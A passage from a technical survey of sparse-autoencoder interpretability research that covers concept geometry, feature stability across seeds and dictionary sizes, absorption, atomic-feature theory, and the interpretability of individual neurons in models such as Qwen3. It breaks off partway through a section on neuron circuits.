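An embedding model places labels close together when they have similar meanings, so sensible clusters in a map of labels are not evidence that the language model groups concepts in that way. The labels "trainers" and "boots" would be close together even if the language model had learned nothing about shoes. As Heap and colleagues found, even features from an untrained model can get accurate labels. This may not matter for finding features. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a browser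 in which users type in a concept and can then check candidate features on new text and by steering.

### Structure at three scales

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure in the directions of Gemma 2 2B's features at small, medium and large scales. At the small scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". They computed the differences between pairs of feature directions and grouped similar differences together, but found mostly noise.

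To find out why, they examined the model's activations on single words in an early layer. Sets such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern were also far from forming parallelograms, because the largest differences between words reflected their length. The parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers removed distracting differences like this with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the known relations between the words to choose the dimensions that best separate those relations. Because this method relies on known relations, the improvement shows that the relations are present in the activations, but not that an SAE's features form parallelograms.

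At the medium scale, the researchers asked whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 were active in each block. They used the phi coefficient to measure how closely the activity of two features is associated. Phi is 0 if the features coincide only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always coincide. For example, if two features are each active in 10 blocks out of 100, phi is 0 when they share one block and about 0.78 when they share eight.

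Li and colleagues used only these co-occurrences to divide the features into groups they called lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They then compared the lobes with clusters made from cosine similarity alone, and separately trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction.

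The team repeated the first test with shuffled cluster labels and the second with random directions, as controls. The real results exceeded the controls by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the lobes match the directions, because with thousands of features even a loose match would be many standard deviations from chance. The team also found that features with higher cosine similarity tended to be active in the same blocks, though less clearly in layer 0 than in layer 12. This result, measured across a whole dictionary, supports the neighbourhoods seen in Claude.

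At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the shape of the whole cloud of feature directions. They found the dimension along which the cloud is widest, then the next widest at right angles to it, and so on for 100 dimensions. The variance fell roughly as a power law, whereas in a round cloud it would be nearly the same in every dimension. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24. By this fit, the 100th dimension has about 11 per cent of the first dimension's variance in layer 12 and about a third in the other two layers. The features in the middle of the model are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions. The researchers suggest that the middle layers may compress information into abstractions, but they did not test this.

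### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts have an order that a single direction cannot represent well. The days of the week repeat, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A circle has this property. If Monday is day 0, day k can go at the point

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Each day is then a turn of about 51 degrees from the one before, so adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

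In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles by grouping features. They divided the features of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations using one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. Days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Distance from the centre varied with how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

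The researchers wanted to exclude shapes that are combinations of simpler parts. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be two independent quantities, and dog breeds might be separate features that never occur together. The researchers therefore scored every cluster on how poorly it could be split in either of these ways. By this score, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The researchers did not know why they had found so few other clusters they could interpret. There may be few to find, or most may have more than two dimensions.

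They also tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, changing only the position on the circle, with everything else set to its average, altered the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane that the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well in layer 6, whereas a circle fitted directly to layer 8's activations had almost no effect there. GPT-2 has the circles too, but got only 8 of the 49 right. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such repeating concepts, so a circular arrangement is not enough by itself to show how a model calculates.

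### Whether anything lies between the days

The positions between the seven points on the circle might also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size. When the team moved the activation up to halfway towards the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early",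 moved the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Sentences that left the day uncertain between two options did not fill the gaps either. Given a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards from one of the two days, not around the circle towards the other. After the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words would give to any weekday, the activations from almost 33,000 web page excerpts formed seven clusters.

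When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2, the model's output changed in seven steps. In layer 28, close to the output, it changed smoothly, which may explain why earlier experiments had suggested a continuous ring. Weekdays are naturally separate, and the team did not test continuous concepts such as colour. But their results show that a position between two known points on a map need not correspond to any intermediate concept.

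### How SAEs represent curves

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, so it needs several features to represent a curve. Because feature strengths cannot be negative, it could cover a circle with four features pointing right, up, left and down, and mix two neighbouring ones to reach the points between them. Neighbouring features would then have a cosine similarity of 0 and opposite ones −1, so a map based on cosine similarity would not show that the four belong together. Alternatively, the SAE could use 24 features at intervals of 15 degrees, each active on a small stretch of the circle. Neighbours would then have a similarity of 0.97, but features on opposite sides would still have a similarity of −1.

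Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as colour, temperature, age and the date. All the SAEs had an explained variance above 0.85, but none represented the curves with a small, fixed group of features. Reconstructions of a curve kept improving as the researchers allowed more features, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies. The features overlapped and partly duplicated one another, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. When the concept was the year, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

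To test whether they could find the members of such a group, the researchers took the top three features each for colours, days and temperature, and compared five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity did not separate the three groups, but measuring how often features were active together did. So did the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates whether one feature makes another more or less likely after accounting for the rest. This model can link features that cover different parts of a curve because those features are rarely active together. When the researchers applied it to a whole dictionary, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of measurement error in science.

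Nine features are a small test, and Engels and colleagues did find their circles with cosine similarity. Li and colleagues also found that direction and co-occurrence agree for lobes of thousands of features. The agreement may be less reliable for small groups. If so, a map by direction shows broad subjects better than it shows which features together represent one concept. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping features afterwards as a workaround, and want methods that look for curved shapes from the start. For vision models, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes such a method, in which features come in blocks.

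### How a curve can use up a dictionary

Splitting a curve among many features also leaves fewer for everything else. An SAE can use an additional feature either to represent a concept it has missed or to describe a curve it already covers in finer detail. If the curve is common and each extra feature still reduces the error a little, training may assign features to the curve rather than to a rare concept.

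Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curve with n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, the loss on curves falls so slowly that they keep absorbing features, and the number of concepts found grows only as

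(number of features)^((1+β)/(1+α))

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a curve and every other concept needed just one feature. A dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million features all represented parts of the curve.

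It is not known whether real SAEs behave like this. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial shapes, a circle could take up dozens of features, and some hollow spheres in higher dimensions could take up at least 10,000. But this happened only when every point was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, the SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension, as in the example with four features on a circle. The distance also varies in GPT-2's circles, which the researchers consider probably the strongest argument that curves do not use up real SAEs' dictionaries.

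Gemma Scope gives some support to that view. If thousands of features were crowded along one curve, many would have almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In some of the dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In a dictionary of 262,000 features, the neighbour in these pairs was always dead, so the pairs were not dividing up a curve.

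The results for Claude 3 Sonnet also suggest that curves did not absorb most of the additional features in its larger dictionaries. If they had, those dictionaries would have covered fewer rare concepts than expected for their size, but coverage grew in step with the number of live features. This is consistent with moderate duplication of the kind Bhalla and colleagues found, but not with a few curves taking up a rapidly growing share of the dictionary.

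## Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

An SAE starts from random weights, and its makers choose how many features it has, how many can be active at once and which text it learns from. If a second SAE for the same model finds different features, a map drawn from the first one partly reflects its starting weights or these choices. To find out how much, researchers train several SAEs and look for features they share.

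### A change of random seed

An SAE's starting weights depend on a number called the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this number. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the feature directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

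The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched features had worse labels on average, but some were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some understandable features that another run would find.

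The share also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. They repeated this with other designs:

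| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The oldest design finds the same features most consistently but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found that features overlap more between runs when training uses an L1 penalty, and less when the dictionary is larger. Features that recur can still be wrong, because every run may produce the same error. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone does not validate a feature's meaning.

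Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens and found that longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8 per cent. Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing them also did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency.

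When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable. So stability distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which label scores may fail to do.

Unstable features may still reflect real structure. Suppose several concepts lie in the same plane. One SAE might cover the plane with arrows pointing north and east, and another with arrows pointing north-east and south-east. No arrow in one has a close match in the other, since they are all at least 45 degrees apart, but both sets cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the unstable features of different SAEs trained on GPT-2 were concentrated in much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space. They also made artificial data with 80 concepts in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The features for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20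 did so only about a quarter of the time.

A map from one SAE may get a region right even though its choice of individual features there is arbitrary. One remedy is to pool the features of several SAEs and keep those that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way, and after brief further training the dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

### Splitting and new features in larger dictionaries

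Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their dictionary of one million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the dictionary of four million, and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million. This division of one feature into several is called feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of features about earthquakes, while the smallest had no related features nearby. A larger dictionary can therefore divide a concept more finely or add one that was missing.

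In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a test called stitching to tell these cases apart. They added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if the smaller SAE already had that information and was now adding it twice.

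Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. Among SAEs for GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error when added to it. By this rule, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature dictionary were new relative to a 768-feature one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

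A feature can also stay the same as the dictionary grows. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star, in dictionaries of three sizes trained on astronomy papers. The largest dictionary also had features for Lyman break galaxies and for a family of cosmological models. These were very different from the star feature and from each other, although tracing nearest neighbours from one size to the next made them look like splits.

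### Absorption

In ordinary splitting, the narrower features together still cover the broad concept. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. A classifier that used both features could identify words starting with L in either case.

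Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe had learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on "short" as the main feature was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

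When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. After they took the first-letter component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model did represent the first letter of "short", but a chart based on the "starts with S" feature would have missed it.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption because "short" always starts with S. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then **s** + **w**. With a separate feature for each direction, both must be active at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the second feature's direction is **s** + **w** instead, that feature can rebuild the activation alone. This direction has length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.4. Both options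 reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the second, which has the lower penalty.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept could occur only alongside another. To measure absorption in real SAEs, the team looked for words that a probe classified correctly even though none of the main first-letter features was active. They counted a case only if one other feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than any other feature. This method probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer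 active features.

### The case against canonical units

If an SAE could find the basic units of a model's representations, a map of them would have a privileged status. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their stitching experiments suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the features of a large dictionary are atomic, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first.

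The first SAE had 49,152 features for GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304, and used about four of them to rebuild the direction of each feature in the first SAE. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the labels of the meta-SAE features used to rebuild a direction, it picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-SAE's features were also similar to those of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

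Leask and colleagues again blame sparsity. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square", which takes two active features. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so it needs only one active feature. Training then favours "blue square" over the two simpler concepts. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size gives the correct set of features, and that people should choose one to suit their purpose.

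The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so much of the Einstein direction may not come from the listed parts. The experiments covered only two models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, so SAEs might still find them under the right conditions.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that much of this variation is what one would see if canonical units did exist. They call these units atomic features, or atoms. They postulate that a model's representation of a text x is

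f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where aᵢ is the direction of atom i and zᵢ(x) is its strength, which is never negative. There are M atoms in total, and at most K of them are present in any text. The directions must also be far enough from cancelling one another that, for some fixed γ above zero,

‖v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_Ma_M‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero numbers. Two lists of at most K strengths can differ in at most 2K places, so this condition ensures that different combinations of atoms never give the same representation.

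The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the texts are rich, meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely enough. It then applies to any dictionary that reproduces f exactly and meets the same condition on its directions. If such a dictionary has M directions and uses at most K at a time, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K at a time on some texts. No such dictionary, whatever its size, can use fewer than K on every text. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more.

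The blue-square dictionary seems to contradict this, since it uses one feature where the six simple concepts need two. This works because the example is not rich. Nothing in it is both blue and red, and colour and shape are always equally strong. If blue could be strong while square was weak, a single "blue square" direction would no longer fit every case. The dispute therefore depends partly on how freely concepts combine in real text.

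Real dictionaries are much smaller than M and only approximate the representation. The recovery principle concerns these. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer atoms meet the condition. The proof assumes that the dictionary uses the right K, that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that every atom sometimes occurs without any given other one.

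The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the dictionary size. When α is 2, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed only 10 times as many atoms. The formula does not cover α = 1, the simplest form of Zipf's law. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

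A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a narrow atom such as "dog" never occurs without a broad one such as "pet". Under this theorem, a large enough dictionary has a feature for the broad atom and one for each narrow atom. Each feature is active on the same texts as its atom, though its direction may differ.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg derive three predictions:

1. Many features of a small dictionary have matches in every larger one.
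2. Dictionaries trained on different texts share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries contain both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them, even if medium-sized dictionaries have lost the broad ones.

### Persistence in larger dictionaries

To test the predictions, the researchers trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They used about 90 million texts and raised K from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. They matched directions one to one, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. A feature counted as persistent only if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

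| Features | Gemini: matched with another seed | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match at all five larger sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that features simply split as dictionaries grow. The number of persistent Gemini features rose from about 3,000 in the 4,096-feature dictionary to nearly 16,000 in the 32,768-feature dictionary, although their share fell. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At 32,768 features, changing only the random seed left almost as many features unmatched as increasing the dictionary size did, so much of the apparent effect of size in larger dictionaries may come from the seed.

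### Features that disappear and return

The third prediction is directly about splitting. In the Gemini dictionaries, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg followed the feature that best identified words starting with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words on which the feature was active.

| Features | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
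| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 features, narrower features had replaced the broad one on most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". In the largest dictionary, the broad feature was again active on nearly all the words, alongside the narrower ones. The researchers also tested how well single features identified word beginnings, places and groups of organisms at different levels of detail. At each level, average accuracy was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

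However, those dictionaries also had a higher K. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same K of 128, the broad "a" feature no longer disappeared at medium sizes. The splitting in this example therefore seems to come from allowing too few active features, not from dictionary size. Chanin and colleagues likewise found that absorption is more common when fewer features are active.

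However, a higher K reduced the share of persistent features in five of the six small and medium dictionaries that the researchers retrained. This result fits poorly with a theory that assumes the same K at every size, although a small dictionary covers fewer of the atoms in each text and so may need fewer active features.

The researchers suggest that splitting happens because small dictionaries learn "molecules", directions that mix several atoms. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature combined mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the largest dictionary had separate features for these. The neighbourhoods in Claude's map could have a similar cause. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz may point in similar directions because both contain part of an atom for San Francisco. If so, a dictionary with enough features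 and a suitable K would separate the atoms, and much of the closeness would disappear.

The Gemini results give this some support. Among the features for two-letter beginnings with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in the dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.01 in the largest dictionary. However, the researchers treated the largest dictionary's features as stand-ins for atoms, and those features may themselves be mixtures.

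### A change of training data

For the second prediction, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the features in one dictionary had a match in another. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the share was usually about 1 per cent and at most 15 per cent. The SAE features therefore depend much less on the training text than principal components do. But some of the collections overlap, and a new seed would leave many features unmatched even with identical text, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the data.

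The amount of training text matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with ones trained on 500 million. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose, and got these shares of matching features for Gemma 2 2B:

| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
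| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 50 million activations, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million, but most features did not match. More data did not consistently reduce absorption. The share of features that matched may be too high, because in two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the feature had the same number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights, which could make matches more likely. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, after learning from Google DeepMind's team that all its SAEs started from one seed.

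### How far the results support the theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested embeddings of whole texts, whereas most of the maps described so far use activations for single tokens. They suggest testing residual streams next. Existing results on activations are mixed. About half of the features in Gerasimov's main GPT-2 experiment were stable across seeds, but the unstable share levelled off despite much more training.

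The matching threshold is also fairly loose. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a feature's matches in two larger dictionaries could be at right angles to each other. The researchers also matched features by whether they were active on the same texts, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. By this measure, 60 per cent of the features in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 persisted, as did 66 per cent in the Nemotron dictionary of the same size, so the result does not depend entirely on comparing directions.

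Even so, more than a quarter of the features in those dictionaries had no lasting match, and in the dictionaries of 32,768 features, more than half had none. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only the most common atoms. But because the constant C is unknown, the theory cannot be used to predict how many features should persist, and almost any substantial share would fit. A model without atoms might also give similar results if SAEs tended to learn its most common patterns first. The experiments show that many features survive changes in size and data, but they are weaker evidence that these features are indivisible. Leask's argument still applies to the features that do not persist.

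### Different language models

Directions in two models cannot be compared directly, because each model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions. According to Ghosh and colleagues, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) showed that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. Like the shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found, this similarity between whole sets of features does not mean that each feature has a counterpart.

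Peng, Kleinberg and Garg looked for individual features that matched between Gemini and Nemotron by running the same texts through both and comparing when features were active. Of the 131,072 features in each of the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 (8 per cent) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches included features for specific subjects, such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, comments in computer code and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant.

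Some of the unmatched features probably reflect differences between training runs, since even two Gemini dictionaries trained with different seeds differ in many features. The matches may partly result from training both SAEs on nearly the same texts. A feature that recurs across different models, seeds and training texts would be a better candidate for a general map of concepts than one found in a single dictionary, but no experiment described here varied all three together.

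## Neurons and written descriptions as alternatives to learned features

Many SAE features change when researchers train a second autoencoder on the same model, but the model's neurons stay the same because they are part of the model. Neurons would be the simplest coordinates for a map if people could understand them, but until 2026 most interpretability researchers thought that trying to understand many of them was hopeless.

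### The earlier case against neurons

The residual stream collects the output of every earlier MLP, so an SAE feature there might simply copy a neuron in one of those MLPs. Templeton and colleagues tested this by comparing a random sample of features from their one-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The researchers also read examples for some of the most correlated neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning to the corresponding features.

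A neuron can be understandable without matching any feature, so the team also had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activity on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

### One main job per pole

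In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence about neurons. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including a 2023 OpenAI finding that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

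A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3 compute each neuron's activity from two numbers, g and u:

activity = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the activity is close to zero when g is strongly negative. When g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.9, so the activity is about 5.7 if u is 2 and −5.7 if u is −2. The neuron multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by this activity and adds the result to the residual stream. The positive and negative poles therefore push the residual stream in opposite directions, and they can respond to different things. Counting the poles separately raises the share of units with one job, because a neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs then counts as two single-job units.

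Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Under superposition, by contrast, a network combines concepts because they rarely interfere, so the concepts in one neuron may be unrelated.

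The best evidence for this view comes from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated concepts, because the smallest networks should then have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

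The figure of 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B is less certain. Cammarata says it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one treats as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "Related" is also a loose standard, as it is for neighbouring features on a map. Watching a neuron acquire its jobs in sequence, as Cammarata did, gives better evidence than judging the finished neuron.

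### Tests on a larger model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these claims on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activity.

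The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** A model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
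- **Simulation:** A model predicted the neuron's activity token by token from the description. Replacing the real activity with these predictions, where it was strong, recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- **Synthesis:** A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest test for a description to pass, because random text contains few near misses. A wrong description would be much less likely to pass the synthesis test, but that test covers only a neuron's strongest activity. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

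*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that the sparsity result came from one model. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on a token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model therefore needed an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas SAEs usually describe an activation with at most a few hundred features. This comparison is partly unfair to neurons, because SAE reconstructions often damage predictions much more. Even so, a description of one token in terms of neurons would be very long.

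The same researchers point out that Goodfire's test left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. If that expert is included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The researchers have not yet checked whether this also holds in Goodfire's model, or tested the 90 per cent estimate.

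The results may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary documents could fail on these.

### What neurons contribute to an answer

Some earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that researchers compared SAE features with the numbers in an MLP's output, not with its neurons. Those output numbers, like the numbers in the residual stream, have no particular reason to mean anything individually. This does not explain the result for Claude 3 Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues did use the neurons themselves.

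Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They set every unit outside the circuit to its average activity and measured how much of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb survived:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the whole model − baseline)

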